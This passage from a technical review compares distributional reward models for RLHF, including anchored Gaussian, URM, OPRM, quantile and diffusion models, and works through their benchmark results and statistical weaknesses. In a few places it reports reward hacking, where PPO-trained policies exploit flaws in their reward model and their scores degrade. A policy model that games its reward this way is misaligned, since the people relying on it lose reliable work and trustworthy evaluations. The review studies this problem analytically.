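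Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten now changes the pass rates. A mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 would give 0.71 and 0.67 instead of 0.84 and 0.50.

The two labels sort each training response into one of three classes: below both thresholds, between them or above both. The anchor loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The total loss is the preference loss plus 0.1 times the anchor loss. Fang and colleagues also prove how fast the estimated means and deviations converge to the true ones.

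Two known pass rates per response determine its mean and standard deviation, so the identification result doesn't use the comparisons. These pass rates provide far more information than is needed to fix the two constants in Proposition 1. The anchor labels are therefore a second source of information about quality, which matters when interpreting the experiments.

### Accuracy, Brier scores and policy training

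Fang and colleagues trained their models on four datasets with split votes. The votes in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 come from people, and those in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models. The team counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded pairs with exactly even totals, so their study of disagreement excludes the most evenly divided cases.

None of the datasets had suitable anchor labels, so the researchers made them from the scores of other models. They used Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing scalar reward model, and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which each graded every response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, with half of the weight on following instructions and factual correctness. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, so the labels place each response in the bottom quarter, the middle half or the top quarter.

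The baselines were a plain Gaussian model and two Bradley-Terry models, one trained on soft labels and one on majority votes. The main test was RewardBench, which has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Accuracy is the share of pairs a model ranks correctly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The table lists accuracy, then Brier score, for three combinations of training data and Llama backbone size (in billions of parameters).

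| Reward model | HelpSteer3, 3B | MultiPref, 8B | HelpSteer2, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 79.4%, 0.169 | 72.6%, 0.203 | 87.1%, 0.130 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 77.7%, 0.178 | 69.0%, 0.244 | 85.1%, 0.141 |
| Plain Gaussian | 78.7%, 0.168 | 78.3%, 0.178 | 88.2%, 0.119 |
| Anchored, Skywork | 82.7%, 0.147 | 82.9%, 0.151 | 88.0%, 0.129 |
| Anchored, DeepSeek-Pro | 79.9%, 0.167 | 80.7%, 0.164 | 88.8%, 0.117 |
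| Anchored, DeepSeek-Flash | 83.8%, 0.141 | 83.1%, 0.158 | 87.6%, 0.132 |

On HelpSteer3, the plain Gaussian model did no better than Bradley-Terry, while the best anchored model scored more than four points higher than both. On MultiPref with the larger backbone, the plain Gaussian model scored almost six points higher than Bradley-Terry, and anchors raised the score by up to five more. On HelpSteer2, the anchors hardly mattered, and the plain Gaussian model beat two of the three anchored models.

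Gains were smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences on which all the models did much worse. With HelpSteer3 and the 3B backbone, the best anchored model scored 63.0% and Bradley-Terry 60.9%. With MultiPref and the same backbone, Bradley-Terry scored 59.3%, slightly better than the 58.2% of the model with DeepSeek-Flash anchors. The tables give a single figure for each model, without a range over training runs, so differences of a point or two don't mean much. The larger gains are probably real, since they appear with several datasets and anchor sources.

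The researchers then used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a 1B Llama model in two ways. One was best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, with N up to 64. The other was training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model, as a proxy for true quality on 500 held-out prompts.

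In best-of-N selection, the anchored models did best, led by the one with Skywork anchors, and the three baselines performed similarly. Ranking the candidates by a low quantile improved the results further. The baselines differed more under PPO, where policies trained with the plain Gaussian model and with majority-vote Bradley-Terry soon scored worse on UltraRM. Fang and colleagues attribute this decline to reward hacking. Policies trained with the anchored models stayed stable.

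### Identification or extra supervision

These results may have arisen because the anchors fixed the scale, as they should in theory, or because the anchors passed on information about answer quality from Skywork and DeepSeek.

Proposition 1 is strong evidence against the first explanation for accuracy and Brier scores. The changes of zero and scale it describes leave every preference probability the same, so choosing one version over another cannot alter either measure. A fixed scale might still help indirectly, by making training more stable or helping the network generalise. But the ambiguity exists for every dataset and backbone, so it should also have held back the plain Gaussian model on HelpSteer2, where that model did well.

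The second explanation is plausible because the anchor sources are accurate. An appendix reports RewardBench accuracy of 93.1% for Skywork, 86.1% for DeepSeek-Pro and 81.7% for DeepSeek-Flash, so a student model can improve a lot by training partly on Skywork's verdicts. But the anchored models do more than copy their sources, since the one with DeepSeek-Flash anchors reached 83.8% on HelpSteer3, higher than DeepSeek-Flash itself.

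A fairly simple control could separate the explanations: a model trained with the same anchor labels and the same two losses, but with the deviation held at a single value for all responses. If it matched the anchored Gaussian model, the learned variance would not explain the gain. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes such a model. The appendix tests the anchor sources only on their own.

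The scale does matter in PPO. The training settings list a single KL coefficient, 0.02, and inflated reward scores weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Majority-vote labels are known to inflate score gaps, and nothing restrains the scale of the plain Gaussian model. Only the policies trained with these two reward models deteriorated. Unless the training code standardised the rewards first, too weak a penalty may have caused part of the failure, and a larger coefficient might have prevented it without any anchors.

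The anchored deviation also probably does not measure how much people disagree. The proof assumes that the anchor labels and the votes come from the same random utility, so that a response that divides raters passes a threshold only some of the time. In the experiments, each response gets one fixed score from one model and passes or fails once (the DeepSeek judges ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from their output). A network flexible enough to fit these labels perfectly would make its deviations as small as it could, so any deviation that the anchor loss leaves in place reflects how hard it is to predict Skywork's or DeepSeek's score from the text. The soft labels push the deviations up, since a 60–40 vote requires some noise, but the external model sets the unit of that noise.

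Anchoring weakened the correlation between the learned means and deviations, which shows that the second head now contains new information, but not what that information is. A simulation comes closer to a test, because the true means and deviations are known and the anchored model recovered both. But the researchers generated the simulation's anchor labels and votes from the same utilities, an assumption that doesn't hold for the real labels. HelpSteer2 would allow a better experiment. Several people rated each of its responses, so the shares who gave at least a 3 and at least a 4 could serve as human anchors.

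### Variance from ratings

Ratings already have a zero and a unit, so a model can also learn its variance from them directly. Lou and colleagues did this in 2024 with their Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM). It uses the HelpSteer2 ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and its output head gives a mean m and a standard deviation s for each attribute. For a rating R, the likelihood loss is, up to a constant,

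log s + (R − m)² / (2s²)

If otherwise identical responses receive ratings of 2 and 4 equally often, the loss is smallest at m = 3 and s = 1. Multiplying both by ten would make the fit much worse, so the ratings fix the scale. When the model is trained on individual raters' scores, s includes their disagreement, but with one averaged score per response, it measures only how far that average tends to lie from the prediction.

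URM then combines the attribute scores into one reward with a weighted sum, and measures uncertainty in human preferences by adding up the variances. Adding the variances treats the attributes as independent, although a factual error may well lower the ratings for correctness and helpfulness together. It also counts an attribute's variance in full even when that attribute has little weight in the reward.

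Lou and colleagues trained URM from two existing scalar reward models and compared it with a version that outputs a single number per attribute. They also tried a second loss, which penalises the squared distance between the rating and a score drawn from the Gaussian. The table gives RewardBench scores.

| Version | Starting from Skywork-RM | Starting from Fsfairx-RM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
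| One number per attribute | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian, squared error on sampled scores | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Gaussian, likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

URM's headline result, 92.9, comes from the squared-error version. Its average loss is (m − R)² + s², which is smallest when s is zero, so training doesn't encourage a realistic spread. Training the likelihood version does, but that version scored below the model with no distribution in both columns. Lou and colleagues suggest that sampling noise makes the scores more robust, and they use the likelihood version wherever they need an uncertainty estimate.

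Model uncertainty was estimated by training three URMs with different random seeds and batches of data. One measure is the largest gap between the three rewards. Another is the largest variance that any of the three predicts, which reflects both kinds of uncertainty. The unfamiliar inputs were numerical calculations, a known weakness of language models at the time. The gaps between models were larger on these inputs, as hoped, but so were the variances predicted by a single URM. People who check a calculation should agree about it, so at least some of that variance must come from model uncertainty rather than differences in taste.

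The uncertainty estimates were still useful. On held-out prompts, the reward models ranked pairs more accurately after the researchers removed the pairs with high uncertainty. They also tested URM with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement-learning step. Training on every pair that URM had labelled gave poor results, and in some rounds made the policy worse. Training on only the less uncertain half produced a better policy than training with the reward model recommended for that setup. With PPO and no uncertainty penalty, the policy beat its starting model in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. It won more often when the researchers reduced the reward for responses whose uncertainty exceeded a chosen threshold. The best threshold was 50, a value that has meaning only on URM's scale.

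### Overlap as a measure that needs no scale

A developer who has only comparisons can look for a measure of uncertainty that does not depend on the missing unit. The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), which dates from March 2025 and which Fang and colleagues count among the mean-and-variance models, points in this direction. It has the same two outputs and learns them from ordinary preference pairs, but it measures uncertainty by how much two reward distributions overlap. The measure is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. For two Gaussians it equals

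√(2ss′ / (s² + s′²)) · exp(−z² / 4)

with the same z as in the preference probability. Multiplying all the means and deviations by ten changes neither factor, so the overlap survives both of the changes in Proposition 1.

The votes still don't fully determine the overlap. With a gap of 1 and deviations of 1, the overlap is 0.88. With deviations of 0.2 and 1.4, the predicted vote is the same 76%, but the overlap is only 0.47. If the two deviations are equal, the first factor is 1 and the overlap can be computed from the predicted vote alone. Any further information in the overlap comes from the ratio of the deviations, which a single comparison doesn't determine.

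Overlap also describes a pair of responses, and it is high for two excellent answers that everyone likes equally. To get an uncertainty for one response, developers would have to average its overlap with other responses, and the result would depend on which ones they chose.

PURM presents its likelihood as a generalisation of Bradley-Terry, whose logistic noise might supply the missing unit. If a model draws each reward from a Gaussian and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the draws, the logistic curve's fixed width rules out exact rescaling, but close approximations are still possible. For example, doubling all the score gaps in a model with no variance and giving every response a standard deviation of 1.95 changes the predictions by no more than about 1.5 percentage points for any pair. An enormous dataset could in principle distinguish the two models, but a few votes per pair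 cannot.

### Several Gaussians for one response

A single Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot represent raters who are split between 1 and 5. *PRISM* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted mixture of Gaussians, trained in two stages from pairwise comparisons. Each component, or expert, is meant to capture one of several conflicting preferences. The experts' variances are meant to represent the model's uncertainty, and they reduce the influence of unreliable rewards during policy training. Zhou and colleagues report better accuracy and generalisation than with scalar reward models, and less reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

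The variance of a mixture with weights α_k, means m_k and deviations s_k does split into two parts:

Var(U) = Σ_k α_k (m_k − m̄)² + Σ_k α_k s_k²

where m̄ is the overall mean. Two narrow experts at 1 and 5 give a variance of about 4, nearly all from the first term. Two experts that both sit at 3 with a deviation of 2 also give a variance of 4, all from the second term. Comparisons can distinguish these cases. Against a response that everyone scores 4, the divided response wins half the time and the other one wins only 31% of the time.

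The interpretation of the second term is harder to defend. If raters' scores really vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a model fitted by maximum likelihood will keep that deviation however many comparisons it is trained on, so the deviation represents rater disagreement rather than model uncertainty. Training the mixture on increasing amounts of data and checking whether the experts' variances shrink would show which of the two they represent. The zero point and scale would still be undetermined, because adding a constant to all the experts' means, or multiplying all their means and deviations by ten, doesn't change the probability that one independent draw is higher than another.

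## Categorical, quantile and diffusion reward models

A mixture of Gaussians can have several peaks, but developers must choose the number of components in advance. Three other designs avoid that choice. A categorical model assigns a probability to each of a few fixed scores. A quantile model outputs the scores below which given shares of the ratings fall, and a diffusion model generates sample scores. All three can represent a response that half the raters score 1 and half score 5. Whether the learned distribution describes raters' opinions depends mostly on the training data.

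### Probabilities on fixed scores

Suppose response y has score i with probability p_i, and response y′ has score j with probability p′_j. If a comparison is again a contest between two independent draws, the model can compute the result exactly by adding up every combination:

P(y ≻ y′) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i · p′_j · w(i, j)

The weight w(i, j) is 1 if i is greater than j and 0 if i is less than j. For ties, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a weight of ½, while the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), introduced in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), uses 0.

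The rule for ties makes a large difference when two responses are close. Suppose y has a 20% probability of scoring 3 and an 80% probability of scoring 4, while y′ has a 50% probability of each. The score drawn for y is higher 40% of the time, the score drawn for y′ is higher 10% of the time, and they tie 50% of the time. With half credit for ties, the model predicts that 65% of raters prefer y. With no credit, it assigns 40% to y, 10% to y′, and the remaining 50% to ties, which the labels never record.

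Giving ties no credit can also create false peaks. Suppose raters cannot tell two mediocre responses apart, so each wins half the time. If the model puts both entirely on 3, the half-credit rule predicts the correct 50%, but the no-credit rule gives each possible label a probability of 0, which makes the loss infinite. The no-credit loss is smallest when the draws never tie and each response wins half the time. The model can do this by putting the first response on 3 and splitting the second equally between 1 and 5. The second response then appears to divide raters, although they don't disagree about it.

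A categorical model's scores are limited to 1 through 5, but the double sum uses only their order. Changing the top score from 5 to 50 would leave every predicted preference the same, but it would raise the mean of a response split evenly between the lowest and highest scores from 3 to 25.5. Equal spacing is therefore an assumption that developers cannot test with comparisons.

### Reading a rating from the language model's output layer

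OPRM gets a rating distribution from a language model's existing output layer. It prompts the model to grade a response from 1 to 9 according to written criteria, and the prompt ends with "Score:". The model computes a probability for every token, or unit of text, that could come next. OPRM takes the probabilities of the nine digits and divides each by their total. If the digits 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 and the other digits have practically none, the rating distribution is 25%, 50% and 25%.

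The scale stops at 9 because most language models split 10 into two tokens, which would require a second step. The reward is the average rating, 8 in this example. Using the most probable digit instead lowered benchmark performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because many responses then tied.

The language model associates higher digits with better work before any preference training, which gives the scale a sensible starting point. The developers then fine-tune the model on preference pairs, using the negative log of the double sum as the loss. They interpret a wide distribution as low confidence and several peaks as disagreement among annotators, but the training objective only weakly supports this interpretation.

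### Why single-winner labels push probability to the ends

Consider a pair with one recorded winner, and hold the loser's distribution fixed. Move a small probability ε of the winner's distribution from score k to score k + 1. That probability now beats the part of the loser's distribution on k, with which it used to tie. Under OPRM's rule, the likelihood rises by

ε · p′_k

This amount is never negative, and neither is the increase when ties get half credit, ½ε(p′_k + p′_{k+1}). The same argument applies in reverse to the loser, so moving its probability down a score never causes a decrease.

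On a scale from 1 to 5, the process can continue until the winner has all its probability on 5 and the loser has all its probability on 1. The double sum then has only one nonzero term, 1 × 1, so the likelihood is 1 and the loss is 0. No prediction can have a lower loss, even if raters would have called the winner only slightly better than average and the loser only slightly worse.

The likelihood would also be 1 if the winner had all its probability on 4 and the loser had all its probability on 3. But a language model's output layer never assigns a probability of exactly 0, so the two distributions always overlap somewhat. Suppose each response has 90% of its probability on one score and 2.5% on each of the other four. OPRM's likelihood is then 0.88 with the peaks at 4 and 3, and 0.95 with the peaks at 5 and 1. Training on single-winner labels therefore still favours the ends of the scale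 even after the responses are in the right order.

Soft labels would remove much of this pressure, as they do for the score gaps in a Bradley-Terry model. If ties get half credit, the model can match a soft label of 0.75 only when the two distributions overlap. Conflicting labels on similar pairs have a similar effect. A categorical model trained on single winners can therefore keep some spread, but the spread reflects how consistently the model can predict winners from the text.

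### Region Flooding Tuning

Region Flooding Tuning, an additional training method proposed for OPRM, uses a label of good, normal or bad for each response. Bad covers scores 1 to 3, normal 4 to 6, and good 7 to 9. A first version, Region Tuning, counts only the terms of the double sum in which both scores lie in their labelled regions.

The quality labels limit how far training can move a response's score. If a rater prefers one bad response to another, the only score pairs that count are 2 against 1, 3 against 1, and 3 against 2. The best prediction gives the winner a score of 3 and the loser a score of 1, whereas training without the quality labels would push the winner towards 9.

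If the labels differ, the regions do not overlap. When a good response is compared with a bad one, all nine score combinations count equally, so the likelihood reaches 1 once each distribution lies within its region. The developers see this as a drawback because training no longer separates the scores within those regions. "Flooding" adds neighbouring combinations until the permitted area in the grid of scores is a triangle instead of a square. The likelihood then again increases with higher scores for the winner and lower scores for the loser.

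The quality labels limit the pressure towards the ends of the scale, and flooding deliberately restores part of it. In a test on 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses chosen by experts, the tuned model's scores moved towards 7–9 for the good responses and 1–3 for the bad ones. The test included no average responses, so it doesn't show whether the model still uses the middle of the scale.

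The labels also don't record how much people disagree. For general data, GPT-4o scored each response on several qualities, and the developers converted the average into a single level. They corrected the level by hand where a mathematics or coding answer was wrong. A response that half the raters consider good and half consider bad would get one label. The paper suggests that future work could allow several levels for an ambiguous response.

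The developers trained OPRM on Qwen2.5 language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives benchmark scores before and after the additional tuning. PPE Preference is the benchmark Fang and colleagues call PPE-P. PPE Correctness tests whether a model can pick out correct answers to questions with checkable solutions. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model size | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
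| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 87.8 → 86.2 | 61.1 → 62.3 | 61.3 → 62.4 | 71.5 → 70.1 | 70.4 → 70.3 |
| 14B | 89.3 → 87.3 | 63.0 → 63.4 | 64.3 → 65.6 | 73.8 → 72.8 | 72.6 → 72.3 |
| 32B | 91.3 → 88.9 | 63.9 → 64.6 | 66.1 → 67.3 | 75.6 → 74.8 | 74.2 → 73.9 |
| 72B | 89.3 → 89.1 | 65.1 → 65.3 | 64.3 → 66.4 | 73.5 → 74.2 | 73.1 → 73.8 |

At every size, the tuning raised both PPE scores and lowered the RewardBench score. The average fell slightly for three of the four models. The developers suspect that GPT-4o's quality labels are noisy outside tasks with checkable answers, which would fit the gains on PPE Correctness.

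The OPRM paper's main claim is an improvement of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Those figures match the gaps between the 32B OPRM model's average of 74.2 and the highest and lowest averages among the public models listed, 71.3 for GPT-4o and 66.8 for a Skywork model. The public models differ from OPRM in size, training data and base model. Replacing OPRM's loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32B model lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points, which is a better estimate of what the categorical distribution adds.

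An experiment on role-playing dialogues, which used labels from human experts, helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the distribution. Without quality labels, the overall score was 63.5 for Bradley-Terry and 64.3 for OPRM. Weighting each pair in the Bradley-Terry loss by the difference between its quality labels raised the scalar model's score to 64.2, and Region Flooding Tuning raised OPRM's to 65.4. With general preference data added, Bradley-Terry scored 66.3 without quality labels and 67.9 with them, while OPRM scored 68.1 and 70.2. A scalar model can therefore gain from quality labels too, although OPRM still led by 1.2 points when both used them, and by 2.3 with the general data.

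### The pinball loss

A quantile model learns from ratings, so it does not have to infer a scale from wins and losses. For a rating R and a predicted τ-quantile q, the pinball loss is

τ · (R − q) if R ≥ q

(1 − τ) · (q − R) if R < q

With τ = 0.7, predicting one point too low gives a loss of 0.7 and predicting one point too high gives a loss of 0.3, so the best prediction is above the median rating.

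Take five ratings of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. Three of them, or 60%, are at most 2, and four, or 80%, are at most 4, so the 0.7-quantile is 4. The total loss has its minimum at the same value:

| Prediction q | Cost of ratings above q | Cost of ratings below q | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | 3.1 |
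| 5 | 0 | 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 | 3.6 |

In general, let F(q) be the share of ratings below q, and suppose no rating equals q exactly. Raising q slightly adds (1 − τ)F(q) per unit to the average loss and subtracts τ(1 − F(q)) per unit, so the net change per unit is F(q) − τ. The loss therefore falls while the share of ratings below q is less than τ, and rises once it is more than τ.

A reward model can approximate the whole distribution by learning many quantiles. If half the ratings are 1 and half are 5, every quantile below 0.5 is 1 and every quantile above 0.5 is 5, so the two peaks appear as a jump in the quantile values at 0.5.

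### The Quantile Reward Model

In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) used this loss to build the Quantile Reward Model (QRM). QRM uses ratings of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code style. The ratings come from eight datasets, each covering only some of the attributes.

QRM starts from Fsfairx-RM, a scalar reward model based on Llama-3-8B that was also a starting point for URM. Dorka froze its backbone and used it to turn each prompt-response pair into a vector. For each of 19 attributes, he then fitted 19 linear models to these vectors, one for each quantile from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, making 361 regressions in total.

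A small gating network then looks only at the prompt and chooses a weight g_m for each attribute m, with the weights summing to 1. A coding question might put more weight on code style, for example. The final quantiles are weighted averages of the attribute quantiles:

Q(τ) = Σ_m g_m · Q_m(τ)

Dorka kept the quantile regressions fixed and trained the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the mean of the final distribution as the score. QRM therefore needs both ratings, which determine the attribute distributions, and comparisons, which determine the weights.

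QRM averages the attributes' quantiles, which does not produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls it one. Suppose a response always scores 0 on one attribute and 1 on another, and each has a weight of 0.5. A mixture would put half its probability on 0 and half on 1. QRM averages the two values at every quantile and puts all the probability on 0.5, so its output doesn't show that the attributes conflict.

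The formula would give the distribution of a weighted sum if all attribute scores rose and fell together, so that whoever rated a response highest for helpfulness also rated it highest for safety. Suppose instead that two attributes each have a weight of 0.5, and that half the raters score the first 1 and the second 0 while the other half do the reverse. Every rater's weighted sum is 0.5, but QRM would predict 0 for half of them and 1 for the other half. The separate datasets can't show which case applies, because they don't contain ratings of the same responses on all 19 attributes.

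QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench. The most relevant comparison is ArmoRM, which also uses a gating network but predicts one number per attribute, and it scored 90.8. QRM's starting model, Fsfairx-RM, scored 83.6, so a model can achieve nearly all of QRM's improvement without predicting a distribution. QRM beat ArmoRM in three categories but did worse on safety (91.1 against 92.2). Dorka suggests that quantiles handle conflicting annotations better, but a 0.4-point difference without repeated training runs doesn't establish that. He also tested a pessimistic reward in policy training.

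He suggests, as future work, training on the raw, conflicting ratings of the same response. With only one rating per response, the learned spread mixes disagreement with quality differences that a linear model cannot detect.

Separate regressions can also contradict each other. By definition, the 0.9-quantile can never be lower than the 0.1-quantile. Suppose, however, that the two predictions depend on one feature v as follows:

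0.1-quantile = 1 + v

0.9-quantile = 4 + 0.2v

At v = 0, the predicted lower and upper quantiles are 1 and 4, which is possible. At v = 5, they are 6 and 5, but no distribution has a lower quantile above a higher one. The lines cross at v = 3.75. Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, and QRM's training does not ensure that they cross outside the range of real inputs.

Sorting the predicted quantiles would restore a valid order without changing their average, so crossing does not affect QRM's score on RewardBench. Crossing matters when developers use individual quantiles, for example to reject responses with a low 0.05-quantile. That quantile is also hard to estimate, because only one rating in twenty should fall below it.

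### How a diffusion reward model works

Diffusion models became known for generating images by gradually removing random noise. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same process to generate scores. Its Diffusion Reward Model (DRM) has two versions. DRM-Multi learns from the attribute ratings used for ArmoRM, and DRM-Pref learns from preference pairs.

Both versions use the frozen backbone of Fsfairx-RM as an encoder, which turns the prompt and response into a vector h. A much smaller network of about 12 million parameters then learns to produce the reward. In DRM-Multi, the reward is a vector of 19 attribute scores. If a dataset has no ratings for an attribute, a mask excludes that attribute from the training loss.

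Training adds Gaussian noise ε to a known reward r₀. At noise level t, the noisy reward is

r_t = √ᾱ_t · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so the original reward gradually disappears. With ᾱ_t = 0.64, a reward of 1 and noise of 0.5 give a noisy reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The network receives the noisy reward, the noise level and the vector h, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. If the network correctly predicts 0.5, solving the equation for r₀ gives (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.

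This process can produce two peaks. Suppose similar responses were rated 1 and 5 equally often. At high noise levels, a noisy reward could easily have come from either rating, so the network learns to predict a value between them. At low noise levels, a value near 4.8 almost certainly came from a 5, so the network learns to predict a value near 5. At inference, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, so some samples end near 1 and others near 5.

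DRM draws 32 samples per response, using ten denoising steps. It draws the samples in parallel, so 32 take hardly longer than one. Scoring a response takes 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for the scalar Fsfairx-RM. To produce a single scalar reward, DRM averages the samples and then averages the 19 attributes with equal weights.

### Doubts about the sampled distribution

The standard settings do not draw samples directly from the distribution that the network learned. During training, Wang and colleagues sometimes replaced h with a blank vector, so the network also learned to predict noise without information about the response. At inference they combine the two predictions:

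ε̂ = ε_blank + ω · (ε_h − ε_blank)

With ω = 1, the combined value is the prediction for the response. DRM uses ω = 7, which exaggerates the difference the response makes. If the prediction is 0.2 with the blank vector and 0.3 with h, the combined value is 0.9.

This exaggeration, known as classifier-free guidance, improves the ranking of responses. On RewardBench 2, DRM-Multi scored 65.6 with ω = 7 and 57.6 with ω = 1, while DRM-Pref scored 65.7 and 61.8. But the settings that rank responses best also distort the learned distribution, so a peak or a variance in the samples could partly come from the guidance.

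DRM-Multi ranked responses much worse with more denoising steps, although more steps should follow the learned process more accurately. Its score fell from 65.6 with 10 steps to 51.3 with 50 and 49.4 with 100. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps only with strong guidance, so the guidance may have caused the decline. A test with ω = 1 and many steps would show how well the undistorted distribution ranks responses. They also compared DRM-Multi's samples with repeated human ratings, and the samples matched the ratings more closely than several simple baselines did.

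### Invented scores for preference pairs

DRM-Pref has a more basic problem, because preference pairs contain no rewards to which training could add noise. Wang and colleagues therefore invent rewards of +0.5 for the preferred response and −0.5 for the rejected one. This one-point margin is the same no matter how much better the preferred response is.

Under the denoising loss alone, the learned distribution would describe how often a response wins. If responses like y win a share p of their comparisons, the distribution assigns probability p to +0.5 and 1 − p to −0.5. Its mean is p − 0.5, and its variance is p(1 − p). The mean ranks responses by their average win rate, as the Borda count does, and the variance adds no information because it depends only on p.

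In the earlier example with responses D, E and F, F has a utility of 2 for every rater. If each response is compared with the other two equally often, F wins 25% of its comparisons, so its distribution has a small peak at +0.5 and a large one at −0.5. Those peaks would look like disagreement, although all raters agree about F. D wins 60% and E wins 65%, so their means are 0.10 and 0.15, and E still ranks first. Neither distribution shows that D is worth 10 to most raters and 0 to the rest.

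DRM-Pref has a second loss, with half the weight of the first. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the rewards the network reconstructs from the noisy targets, which pushes winners and losers further apart. Wang and colleagues show that this loss can serve as an upper bound on a loss for the whole distribution, which would average the preference probabilities before taking the logarithm.

Averaging the losses, as DRM-Pref does, penalises variation in the score gap between winner and loser more heavily than averaging the probabilities first, which tends to make the learned distributions narrower. Suppose the gap is −1 half the time and 3 the other half. Averaging the losses gives 0.68, while averaging the probabilities first gives a loss of 0.49. A constant gap of 1 gives 0.31 with either method.

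Averaging 32 samples instead of one raised DRM-Pref's score on RewardBench 2 only from 64.4 to 65.7, while it raised DRM-Multi's from 56.5 to 65.6. This suggests that DRM-Pref's samples vary little compared with the gaps between responses, as expected from the invented targets and the ranking loss. The remaining variation reflects win rates, the ranking loss and the guidance, not the spread of human ratings, which the model could learn only from ratings.

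### Benchmark averages and the matched comparison

Wang and colleagues evaluated DRM on five benchmarks, one of which, PPE, contributes two scores. The third column of the table gives their averages over all six scores, and the last column gives the averages without RMB.

| Reward model | Output | Average of six scores | Average without RMB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRM-Multi | samples, 19 attributes | 66.2 | 63.9 |
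| DRM-Pref | samples, one score | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| URM | Gaussian per attribute | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| QRM, Llama-3.1 version | quantiles | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| Fsfairx-RM | scalar | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| ArmoRM | one number per attribute | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | scalar | 76.9 | 76.0 |

DRM differs from ArmoRM and QRM in more than its reward head. The QRM in the table uses Llama-3.1 as its backbone, while DRM uses Llama-3. ArmoRM is a closer match, but it combines its attributes with a gating network, whereas DRM weights them equally. The DRM paper nevertheless describes the comparison as matched in data and backbone, and concludes that the reward head explains DRM's lead.

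The RMB comparison has a larger problem because it mixes two measures. RMB contains both pairwise comparisons and best-of-N tasks, and DRM-Multi's score of 78.0 measures only pairwise accuracy. The detailed results in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* show that ArmoRM's 64.6 is an average over both kinds of task, as are the scores of at least four other baselines in the comparison. ArmoRM's pairwise accuracy alone averages 72.5.

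If DRM-Multi's RMB score also includes best-of-N tasks, it falls to about 70.6 and the overall average falls to about 65.0, which reduces DRM-Multi's lead over ArmoRM from 3.9 points to 2.7. Without RMB, the lead is 2.0 points, and DRM-Multi ranks behind both QRM and URM and less than a point ahead of Fsfairx-RM, whose backbone it uses. Fsfairx-RM's original scalar head scores higher than DRM-Multi on PPE Preference (63.1 against 62.5) and RM-Bench (71.7 against 68.8), though it was trained on different data.

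The researchers tuned DRM's settings on RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks in the average. This probably helped DRM there, but ArmoRM still scored higher on it, with 66.5 against 65.6. Across ten evaluations with different random noise, DRM-Multi's average over the six scores had a mean of 65.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Sampling noise cannot explain its lead over ArmoRM, but is large enough to determine whether DRM-Multi or URM ranks higher. All ten evaluations used the same trained model, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

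The scalar Skywork model scores far higher than every distributional model in the table, at a similar size. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DRM does not match the strongest open scalar models and point to its much smaller training set. On these benchmarks, which reduce each response to a single score, whether a model outputs a scalar or a distribution appears to matter much less than its training data.

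### Policy training with the diffusion reward

Wang and colleagues also used three of the reward models to train a language model based on Llama-3.1-8B. All runs used PPO with the same starting model, prompts and training settings. GPT-4.1 judged the resulting policies on the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard v2 benchmarks.

| Policy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 59.4 | 1.0 |
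| Trained with ArmoRM | 71.5 | 1.0 |
| Trained with Fsfairx-RM | 73.6 | 1.3 |
| Trained with DRM-Multi | 74.8 | 2.0 |

The policy trained with DRM-Multi scored highest on both benchmarks, but its lead over the policy trained with Fsfairx-RM is small. Every score on Arena-Hard v2 is close to zero, and the published results include only one score per policy, with no range over training runs. The three reward models also have different scales, so identical settings may not suit them equally well.

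PPO received only one number per response, the mean over 32 samples and 19 attributes. The experiment therefore tests DRM as a scalar reward model.

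## How generative reward models are trained and how their verdicts form a distribution

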